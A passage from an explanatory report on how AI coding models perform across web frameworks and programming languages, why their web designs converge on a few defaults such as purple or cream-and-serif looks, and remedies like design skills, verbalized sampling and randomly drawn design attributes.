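In *WebCompass*, Lei, Che and colleagues (2026) left the back end out of the comparison. They asked four models to build the same 60 websites from scratch in React, in Vue and in plain HTML, CSS and JavaScript. An AI agent then opened each site in a browser, worked through a checklist and gave scores out of 100. The table covers three of the models.

| Model and score | React | Vue | Plain code |
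|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, site runs properly | 79.2 | 72.9 | 79.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, design quality | 56.8 | 58.7 | 62.6 |
| GPT-5.2, site runs properly | 62.1 | 65.1 | 75.1 |
| GPT-5.2, design quality | 47.9 | 45.3 | 56.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, site runs properly | 61.1 | 71.0 | 75.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, design quality | 46.1 | 59.6 | 64.5 |

Plain code matched or beat React on both scores for every model, including the fourth, Qwen3-VL. These models can build a simple new site without React, so if they default to it, there must be another reason. Lei and colleagues suggest that plain code leaves less room for error because it has no build step or framework syntax. But when the task was to repair a faulty site, GPT-5.2 did best in React.

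They also conclude that models consistently do worst in Vue, but that is too strong for new websites, where Gemini 3 Pro did better in Vue than in React on both scores in the table. The weakness is clearer in edits to existing sites, where three of the four models did worse in Vue than in React.

Models had more trouble with Angular, a long-established framework from Google. In *Toward Executable Multi-framework Front-end Code Generation with Self-Correction*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave six models screenshots of web pages and asked for complete projects. On the first attempt, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's projects compiled and ran 95.4% of the time in React and 97.5% in Vue, but only 68.7% in Angular. GPT-4o's rates were 97.3%, 94.9% and 71.1%.

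*MulFCoder* (2026) gives an example of such an error. Angular can insert a value into a page with either square brackets around an attribute's name or double curly braces around the value. GPT-4o used both at once to set a background colour, which is invalid. Deleting the braces fixed the error.

Models can easily fix mistakes like this when given the error message. Li and colleagues left the models unchanged but broke each project into smaller steps and added a small trained controller, which used the build errors to choose whether the model should continue, repair one part or repair several connected files. The Angular success rate rose to 87.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 89.2% for GPT-4o. Much of the models' apparent inability to build Angular projects was therefore a failure to get everything right on the first try.

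These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones may have less trouble with Angular. *DesignBench* (2025), which supplied the test pages, had already found the same pattern among nine models, which did best with plain HTML and CSS, then React and Vue, then Angular.

Li and colleagues blame Angular's low scores on its strict rules for registering each component with the rest of the project, so rarity alone doesn't explain them. Gu and colleagues' results don't separate rarity from strictness, because Actix is both less common and stricter than Express.

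### How far the language gap has closed

*Multi-LCB* (Ivanova, Zadorozhny and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 open-weight models on the same programming problems in twelve languages. Its main comparison used problems published between February and May 2025, to reduce the chance that the models had seen them in training. The table shows the percentage of problems that three of the models solved in one attempt, averaged over ten runs.

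| Model | Python | JavaScript | Rust | Kotlin | Scala |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 71.1 | 70.5 | 70.5 | 71.0 | 54.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 66.3 | 64.6 | 63.1 | 66.0 | 62.3 |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B | 64.4 | 10.8 | 2.8 | 17.3 | 6.0 |

DeepSeek-R1 and the Nemotron model perform almost equally well in Python, but only DeepSeek-R1 keeps most of that performance in the other languages. A large gap between languages is therefore avoidable, and Ivanova and colleagues suspect that the weaker models' reasoning training relied too heavily on Python. None of the twelve languages is as rare as Racket, so the study doesn't show whether the gap has closed for languages that rare.

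A low score does not always mean that a model can't write the language. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B solved 28.8% of the problems in TypeScript but only 6.3% in JavaScript. TypeScript is JavaScript with added data-type labels, so a model that can write TypeScript should be able to write JavaScript. The more likely cause is something incidental, such as how the program reads its input. Ivanova and colleagues acknowledge that their strict input and output format can cause such failures.

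The newer models in *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* worked as agents, so they could run the tests and correct their code. They solved about the same share of 100 problems in Python, Java, Rust and OCaml, except that Google's Gemma 4 did much worse in OCaml. But on the same problems, the models used 1.28 to 1.69 times as many tokens in OCaml as in Python, depending on the model.

Qwen3.6 typically needed one turn (a round of reasoning and commands) to write a working program in Python and six in OCaml. On one problem, it spent 12 turns writing and testing a solution in Python before translating it into OCaml. Gemma 4 struggled more with OCaml's syntax than with the problems themselves, and 92% of its failed OCaml versions did not compile. On one task, it got stuck 14 times and at one stage resubmitted identical code. Once it identified the error, the same algorithm passed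 every test.

An agent asked for a Svelte page might likewise succeed, but after a few more failed builds than in React. The bakery owner would notice only a longer wait or a larger bill.

### Forbidding the usual method

Another way to test ability is to ban the method a model normally uses. In NeoCoder, a 2024 benchmark, a model solves a programming problem, then has to solve it again without a technique that appeared in its solution. Each round adds another ban. A model that keeps finding correct solutions can use more methods than its first answer suggests.

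In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) gave six agents 80 short problems in each of four deliberately strange languages. One of these, Brainfuck, consists of single-symbol commands that move along a row of memory cells and change their contents. Across the four languages, GPT-5.4 solved 99.7% of the problems, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 86.9%, and Kimi K2.5 solved 11.3%.

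The two strongest agents often wrote Python programs that generated Brainfuck instead of writing it directly, so that Python could keep track of the memory cells. On one problem, Opus 4.6 wrote a 1,884-byte Brainfuck program directly, which failed. It then wrote a Python generator, whose 24,500-byte output passed.

When Sharma and colleagues banned the agents from relying on Python, GPT-5.4's score in Brainfuck fell from 79 problems to 29, and Opus 4.6's fell from 64 to 27. Banning frameworks from websites seems to hurt performance far less. The five tools that Imteyaz and colleagues restricted to plain code still produced an interface for every task, and the models in *WebCompass* often did better without React.

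Sharma and colleagues also tried to help the weaker agents. With written advice on the strategy, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved only 12 of 80 Brainfuck problems. When they added a small library of Python helper code that contained no solutions, it solved 64. The code an agent starts with therefore partly determines what it can build. A model that would fail to build good Svelte pages from an empty folder might succeed if a product gave it a working Svelte template.

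### Rare rhymes and rare designs

A model may also have abilities that seldom appear in its output. The 1.1 million poems in *Language Models are Lazy Poets* came from 70,680 prompts covering 15 poetic forms and 248 subjects. All 16 models used the word "light" in more than 40% of their poems. But even Qwen3 4B, one of the smallest, rhymed 3,794 different words, counting only rhymes at most two lines apart.

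The models used most of these rhymes very rarely. The most common 1% of each model's rhyming pairs made up 31% to 50% of all its rhymes, compared with 12% in a collection of human poems. This comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because the human collection has only 1,442 poems. Larger collections contain many more rare pairs, so their top 1% includes more pairs and tends to cover a larger share of the rhymes.

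The lesson about sampling also applies to code. Suppose a model would use Svelte for one bakery page in a thousand. A researcher who collects 100 pages has a 90% chance of seeing no Svelte, and would need about 3,000 pages for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Its absence from a small sample is therefore weak evidence that the model can't write it. Naming Svelte in the request tests this with far fewer pages.

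Oddities are a bigger problem in code than in poetry, though, and even in the poems some of the rare words are mistakes. Qwen models used "unrelentless" in 20 poems, and GPT-OSS produced word fragments such as "oes", from "ech-oes". A rare web design could also be an accident that nobody would want.

Some of the variety came from the prompts, since a poem about prison calls for different words from one about the sea. Fifty identical requests for a bakery page would not add variety in this way. The study also didn't assess the poems' quality, so it shows that the models have a large vocabulary but not that they can use it to write good, original poems.

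### Carrying out a design and thinking of one

*WebCompass* provides some evidence on whether models can carry out a design that someone else has specified. Lei and colleagues started with short requests but found them hard to score, because different models returned widely different pages and it was unclear which ones matched what the user wanted. They did not measure this variation, and each model could still have been reusing the same design choices. They then had a language model expand each request into a document specifying the site's content, behaviour and appearance.

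With these instructions, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 69 out of 100 for implementing the specification. Gemini 3 Pro scored 89.8 on the easy tasks but only 37.6 on the hard ones, which involved longer sequences of actions and more content that changes. The most common error was leaving out a feature that the detailed instructions required.

But an unusual design can be fairly simple, like a newspaper layout for a bakery, and a conventional one, like an online shop, can be very hard to build. The pages in *Generative UI* that followed instructions on colour and font show that models can carry out simple departures from their defaults. To test more unusual layouts, researchers could write pairs of equally detailed specifications for pages of similar complexity, one conventional and one not. If models made more mistakes on the unconventional pages, or reverted to a grid of cards, that would show a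 weakness in carrying out unusual designs.

None of these tests measures whether a model can think of a good unusual design unaided. Lei and colleagues acknowledge that their detailed specifications mainly test how well models follow instructions. Rusia and colleagues found that models vary their designs less than people do, but a model that doesn't vary its designs by default might still invent a good unusual one when asked. If a program picked the design attributes at random and the model built an attractive page from them, that wouldn't settle the question either, because the model would not have chosen the design.

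A direct test would ask both models and human designers for a bakery page that looks unlike most bakery pages but is just as easy to use. Judges who didn't know who had made each page would rate its originality and usability separately, because a page with its parts scattered at random would be original but hard to use. Each model would also get the same request many times, because it might produce the same "unusual" page every time.

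## Attempts to get varied designs from the same model

Tests of ability usually ask a model for one unusual page. Another approach is to change the prompt or the procedure around the model, without changing its weights (the numbers set during training), and check whether a whole set of pages becomes more varied. If it does, the model could already build those pages, even if someone else had to think of the designs, and its usual answers lacked them for some reason other than inability.

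### Drawing the design outside the model

The most thorough attempt for web pages is *Mine, Sample, Render* by Triaridis, Sharp and Jojic, in which a program picks a design at random and the model only builds it. The method has four steps.

First, a language model compares small groups of existing pages and lists design attributes they share or that set them apart, such as left-aligned text or a light neutral background. It merges attributes that mean the same thing, then labels every page in the collection with its attributes.

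Second, the program uses these labels to estimate how often attributes occur together. Suppose 40 of 100 pages have serif headings and 30 have a cream background. If the two were unrelated, about 12 pages would have both. If 24 pages have both, serif headings appear on 80% of the cream pages, twice their overall rate, so the program should often select the two together.

Third, the program goes through the attributes in random order and decides whether to include each one, with a probability that depends on its earlier decisions. Soon no page in the collection matches all of those decisions, so the program uses only the most relevant decisions that still leave at least ten matching pages. This lets it produce combinations that no existing page has. A list of incompatible pairs rules out most contradictions, and the user's requests override the random choices.

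Finally, the model receives the request, the content for the page and the list of drawn attributes, with an instruction to include them all.

The researchers labelled 10,000 of the simple synthetic pages in WebSight with 485 attributes, and 480 of the more realistic and complex pages in Design2Code with 5,484. GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 then built ten pages for each of 100 requests, with and without attributes drawn from these sets. The Vendi scores in the table give the effective number of different pages out of ten. The last column comes from a test in which GPT-5-mini saw ten pages built with drawn attributes mixed with ten built without them, and repeatedly removed the page least like the rest until ten were left.

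| Model and source of attributes | Visual Vendi score | Structural Vendi score | Share of removed pages that had drawn attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, none | 2.45 | 2.16 | – |
| GPT-5.5, WebSight | 4.12 | 3.96 | 95% |
| GPT-5.5, Design2Code | 3.46 | 3.27 | 98% |
| Kimi K2.6, none | 3.15 | 2.43 | – |
| Kimi K2.6, WebSight | 4.08 | 3.84 | 76% |
| Kimi K2.6, Design2Code | 3.24 | 3.27 | 81% |

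Both models received the same drawn designs. With the WebSight attributes, they reached almost the same visual score, although Kimi K2.6 had started well ahead. When the design came from outside the model, the source of the attributes mattered more than which model was used. With the Design2Code attributes, Kimi's visual score barely changed, but its structural score rose by about a third. The researchers suspect that differences in ability explain Kimi's smaller gains, since it did not reliably follow their instruction to avoid JavaScript.

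WebSight, the simpler, synthetic collection, surprisingly produced higher Vendi scores than Design2Code, perhaps partly because of a setting in the program. When only ten matching pages are left and none has a certain attribute, the program still draws that attribute about 8% of the time with WebSight, but only 0.1% of the time with Design2Code. Over hundreds of attributes, the WebSight setting could add many features that don't normally go together, so some of the extra variety might be noise rather than the variety of real websites. The removal test, by contrast, ranked Design2Code higher.

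### Variety without a test of quality

Nobody rated the web pages for quality. The researchers checked only that the code was complete, no image was broken and each page had at least 100 characters of text. They acknowledge that these checks don't establish whether a page is usable or faithful to its content. Their removal test doesn't measure quality either, because an ugly page also stands out.

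They did measure quality in another experiment, in which an agent running GPT-6 Astra designed 20 folding chairs under each of three conditions. Chairs designed independently looked alike and scored 82.4 for quality. When the agent had to make each chair different from the one before, variety rose but quality fell to 70.8. Chairs designed from drawn attributes were the most varied and scored 83.6. Variety evidently doesn't have to reduce quality, at least according to the AI agent that scored the chairs. The result may not apply to web pages, though, because they also have to convey information, such as a bakery's closing time.

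The web test had no condition like the second one, in which the model only tries to make each page different, and none in which attributes were drawn without regard to how often they occur together. The results therefore show that drawn attributes work better than a plain request, but not that the draw needs to use co-occurrence statistics.

In a smaller experiment, GPT-5-mini wrote weather reports for ten cities, and the researchers compared the conditions it described with the weather in 2017. Given only the name of the city, it covered 21% of the combinations of temperature, sky, wind and rain that occurred there. Given 300 example reports based on the previous year's weather, it covered 24%. When a program sampled the conditions instead, coverage rose to 68%. The model repeated itself almost as much with the examples as without them, so a lack of information can't be the only cause of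 the repetition.

### Anthropic's instructions against the generic look

A simpler remedy is to ask the model for less generic designs. Anthropic's guide *Prompting for frontend aesthetics* (Rajasekaran, 2025) states that Claude has extensive knowledge of design, typography and colour but produces safe designs unless prompted otherwise. In November 2025, Anthropic's *Improving frontend design through Skills* called this problem "distributional convergence". On this account, safe, inoffensive designs dominate the web pages in the training data, and without direction a model samples from this high-probability centre.

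Anthropic repeats the frequency explanation without offering counts to support it. HTTP Archive found Tailwind's indigo and the related purples on only about 2% of Tailwind sites, so purple is hardly typical of the web. The explanation also leaves out preference tuning, which could turn a modest preference into a nearly fixed one.

Anthropic's remedy is a skill, a document of instructions that Claude loads only when a task calls for it. The version in the post is a prompt of about 400 tokens. Its instructions are to avoid Inter, Roboto, Arial and purple gradients on white, and to use distinctive typefaces, a dominant colour with sharp accents, layered backgrounds and one well-planned animation as the page loads. It ends with a warning that Claude still tends to converge on other common choices, such as the font Space Grotesk.

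Anthropic may have encouraged that habit. A shorter, fonts-only prompt in the same post lists Space Grotesk among its "good, impactful choices". It also recommends Playfair Display, a serif typeface that became part of a later cliché.

The evidence that the skill works is three pairs of screenshots, each showing a page made with and without it. The pages made with the skill look less generic, but the captions identify them, so the comparison was not blind. One page per request can't show whether pages made with the skill resemble each other. Tessl's *frontend-design*, a registry's copy of a later version, gives the skill an impact score of 1.27 times based on three test scenarios, which are also too few to measure variety.

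The same post introduces a second skill that steers Claude toward the most typical front-end tools. In Anthropic's chat app, Claude had been writing each front end as a single HTML file because the panel that displays it needs one. Anthropic wanted richer applications, so it supplied scripts that set up a React project with Tailwind and shadcn/ui and then pack the result into one file. A user who turned on both skills would get a less typical look, still built with those tools.

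### From purple to cream

By 2026 people were complaining about a different look. Commenters on Hacker News associated AI with cream backgrounds, orange accents and serif type. One remembered first seeing the combination in pages made with Claude Fable, and had thought it looked great until it appeared on every other vibe-coded website.

Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8* describes the same look as the model's consistent "house style", with warm cream or off-white backgrounds, serif headings in typefaces such as Georgia, Fraunces and Playfair, words emphasized in italics, and a terracotta or amber accent. Anthropic considers the style suitable for magazines, hotels and portfolios but a poor fit for dashboards, finance or healthcare. Its guide to Fable 5 covers how that model differs from Opus 4.8, which suggests that Opus 4.8 came first and that the look is slightly older than the commenter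 remembered.

The guide also says that Opus 4.8 needs less prompting than earlier models to produce "distinctive, creative" front ends. Both descriptions can be true, because a cream page with serif headings looks distinctive beside a purple one but not when many other pages share the same style.

The house style may differ between models. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Sonnet 5* says that the model "may settle into a consistent default visual style" but doesn't describe that style. The summaries of newer models' guides in Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, such as those for Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, don't mention design defaults. The problem may have become less severe, or Anthropic may just have chosen to write about other things. *Prompting best practices* still contains the 2025 prompt, which warns about purple but doesn't mention cream.

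Successive versions of Anthropic's *Frontend Design* skill track the changing clichés more closely. In an early version, Anthropic told Claude to commit to a bold direction and "pick an extreme". A later version lists three looks that AI-generated pages cluster around: a cream page with serif type and terracotta, a nearly black page with a single bright green or red accent, and a page with thin rules, square corners and dense columns like a newspaper's. A bakery page laid out like an old newspaper may therefore no longer be as unusual as it sounds.

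Tessl's copy adds identical rounded cards with soft grey shadows, and "template chrome" such as small capitals above every heading. It also notes that the terracotta is often close to the accent colour of Anthropic's products. Claude Marketplaces' *frontend design*, another listing of the skill, mentions the cream palette and the cards and gives 21 August 2026 as its last update. Anthropic's warnings therefore shifted in roughly nine months from purple to something close to its own brand colours.

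It is unclear where the cream look came from. One Hacker News commenter pointed out that several AI companies use beige and orange in their branding because the colours seem soft and unthreatening. Claude might have learned the style from pages about Claude, or from raters who were tired of purple and preferred something warmer. The 2025 instructions might also have contributed, if pages made with them entered later training data. But OpenAI has also warned developers about cream palettes, so Anthropic's brand and prompts probably don't fully explain the style.

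### Why a ban can install a new default

Anthropic warns in both model guides that generic instructions, such as telling the model not to use cream, tend to move it to "a different fixed palette" instead of producing variety. Anthropic gives no figures for this effect.

Banning a model's most common design choice does not in itself make the remaining options more equally likely. Suppose a model would make 98% of its bakery pages cream, 1.9% dark green and 0.1% something else. If a ban on cream leaves the other options in the same proportions, dark green will account for 1.9 of the remaining 2 percentage points, or 95% of pages. In a real model, the ban is part of the prompt and can change the other probabilities too, so the result won't be this exact.

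Preference tuning can likewise replace an old model's default design with a different one in the new model. Someone who compares one page from each model will see progress, even if the new model's pages are as similar to each other as the old model's were.

Shared instructions make this more likely because they steer everyone's designs in the same direction. Anthropic counts 1,134,112 installs of its design skill. If most of those users ask for a page without describing a style, their requests all give Claude the same list of things to avoid.

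Later versions of the skill try to fix this by changing the procedure. Claude first writes a short plan with four to six named colours, the typefaces and a layout. It then considers what it would have produced for a similar request and revises any part of the plan that matches. Anthropic also suggests keeping notes on earlier designs, since human designers remember their past work and try to do something new. Notes would give the model some of the information it lacks in a new conversation. This would help a user who makes many pages, but two bakery owners with separate notes could still get similar designs.

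### Asking for several answers and drawing one

Verbalized sampling is another way to use a model's wider knowledge without retraining it. Zhang and colleagues, who attribute much of the repetition to typicality bias, proposed it to reduce that repetition. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains it with a request for five jokes about coffee "and their corresponding probabilities". The model might give the first joke 0.35 and the second 0.25. A program then picks one of the five at random, using these probabilities as weights.

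Asking for a list of five is meant to help because the most likely single answer is always the same joke, while a list has to contain others. Using a program to pick from the list at random also matters, because models are poor at making random choices, even when they can describe the right probabilities.

Much of the benefit of verbalized sampling may come from asking for a list of answers rather than from asking for their probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method with a plain request for many answers, using questions that have many valid ones. With up to 100 answers and the method's original prompt, GPT-4o found 77.6% of the valid answers, compared with 76.3% for the plain request. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters found 89.3% with verbalized sampling and 83.0% with the plain request. With a different prompt format, GPT-4o found fewer valid answers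 when it had to state probabilities (87.2%) than when it didn't (92.8%). The study concluded that verbalized sampling performed about the same as the plain request, if not worse.

*DivAlgo* (2026) tried verbalized sampling on code. Three open-weight models each wrote 50 solutions to each of 1,000 programming problems, in ten calls that asked for five solutions each. The 50 solutions contained an average of 3.6, 5.8 or 7.5 effectively different algorithms, depending on the model, compared with 8.1, 8.4 and 13.0 in human sets of the same size. The models' solutions were still less varied than the human ones, though the human solutions probably come from many different people.

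*TurboEvolve* (2026) adapts the prompt to a search for better programs, such as one that packs 26 circles. Each call returns several complete programs with probabilities that add up to 1, and the search can then build on the ones that work best. The search uses variety to find one excellent program, so it doesn't matter if another user's search ends with the same one.

Generating five complete websites to use only one would be slow and take a lot of compute. It would take less to ask for five short descriptions, pick one at random and build only that. But a model might give every bakery the same five descriptions, so a thousand bakeries would share five designs, which is only slightly better than sharing one. None of these studies tested the method on web pages.

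### Avoiding, specifying and drawing

Anthropic recommends two alternatives to a ban. One is an exact specification, which it says Claude follows precisely. Its example, for a company selling food supplements, specifies five shades of grey by colour code, a corner radius of 4 pixels and an angular typeface with wide spacing. The layout it specifies is much more conventional: a large opening statement, a grid of three or four benefits, a section on ingredients and a closing call to action. A page can therefore follow a detailed specification and still have the usual structure.

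Anthropic also suggests having Claude propose four visual directions, each with a background colour, an accent colour and a typeface, and letting the user pick one. Anthropic says this gives "meaningfully different directions across runs" and recommends it for Sonnet 5 because developers can't change that model's temperature. *Claude Design is just a 30,000-character prompt in a trench coat*, an account of the hidden instructions in Anthropic's design product, describes a similar rule to offer at least three variations, starting with basic ones and becoming more creative. For users who express no preference, the same instructions fall back on Helvetica and slightly tinted whites, which gives those users a new shared default.

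The approaches differ mainly in who chooses the design.

| Approach | Who chooses the design | What a thousand bakery owners would probably get |
|---|---|---|
| Ban a common style | The model | Mostly the model's next default |
| Give an exact specification | The owner | As much variety as the owners' own ideas contain |
| Ask for four proposals | The model, then the owner | Some variety, unless the proposals repeat or most owners pick the safest |
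| Draw attributes with a program | The program | A different combination for almost everyone |

An exact specification works for a designer, but an owner who can't name a typeface can't write one. Even the Washington students, whose grade depended partly on avoiding generic AI design, made sites that resembled one another. A product could draw the design attributes itself, so that its users wouldn't need to know anything about design, and it could record past draws to avoid repeating them.

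Random drawing can produce designs that don't suit the subject. In the web test by Triaridis and colleagues, the program drew from the whole collection of pages, rather than only those of similar businesses, and then added whatever the request specified. An undertaker was therefore as likely as a toy shop to draw a cheerful palette. Anthropic's newer instructions instead tell Claude to find its ideas in the subject itself, in its materials and vocabulary. That should produce more suitable pages, but two bakeries might again end up with the same flour-coloured background.

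Another suggestion is to have an image model draw the page and a code model copy it. A former Figma employee who left to build a product that works this way recommended it on Hacker News and acknowledged the bias. Commenters disagreed about whether the example pages still looked AI-generated. This approach also leaves the design to the image model, whose output can be repetitive too. When Triaridis and colleagues had GPT Image 2 draw ten pictures from one caption, the effective number of different images was 2.2. Using sampled attributes raised it to 6.7.

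### Rewarding variety during training

All these methods have to be repeated with every request. Training could instead spread the model's probability over more designs, so that two people who each write a plain one-sentence prompt would have a good chance of getting different pages.

Le Bronnec and colleagues tested a reward for difference and found that it made programs more varied without making them less correct. This supports the explanation that models lack an incentive to vary their output. *PRISM* (2026) trains models to give several kinds of correct answer when sampled repeatedly, and reports that this preserves variety during later reinforcement learning on mathematics and code.

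Neither method transfers directly to web design, because someone would first have to define a useful difference between two pages. A measure based on code, like the plagiarism detector that Le Bronnec and colleagues used, might treat two card grids as different if one used React and the other plain HTML, even if they looked identical in a browser. A measure based on screenshots would rate them as similar, but a model could score as more varied by changing the background colour at random and leaving the cards in place.

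The reward would also need a reliable judge of quality, or the model could be rewarded for pages that differ only because they are bad. Even if the judge scored one style higher than others, multiplying its score by a measure of difference, much as Orney and colleagues did for reasoning problems, would reward the model for producing several good pages instead of one. No one has yet reported training a model this way on web pages.
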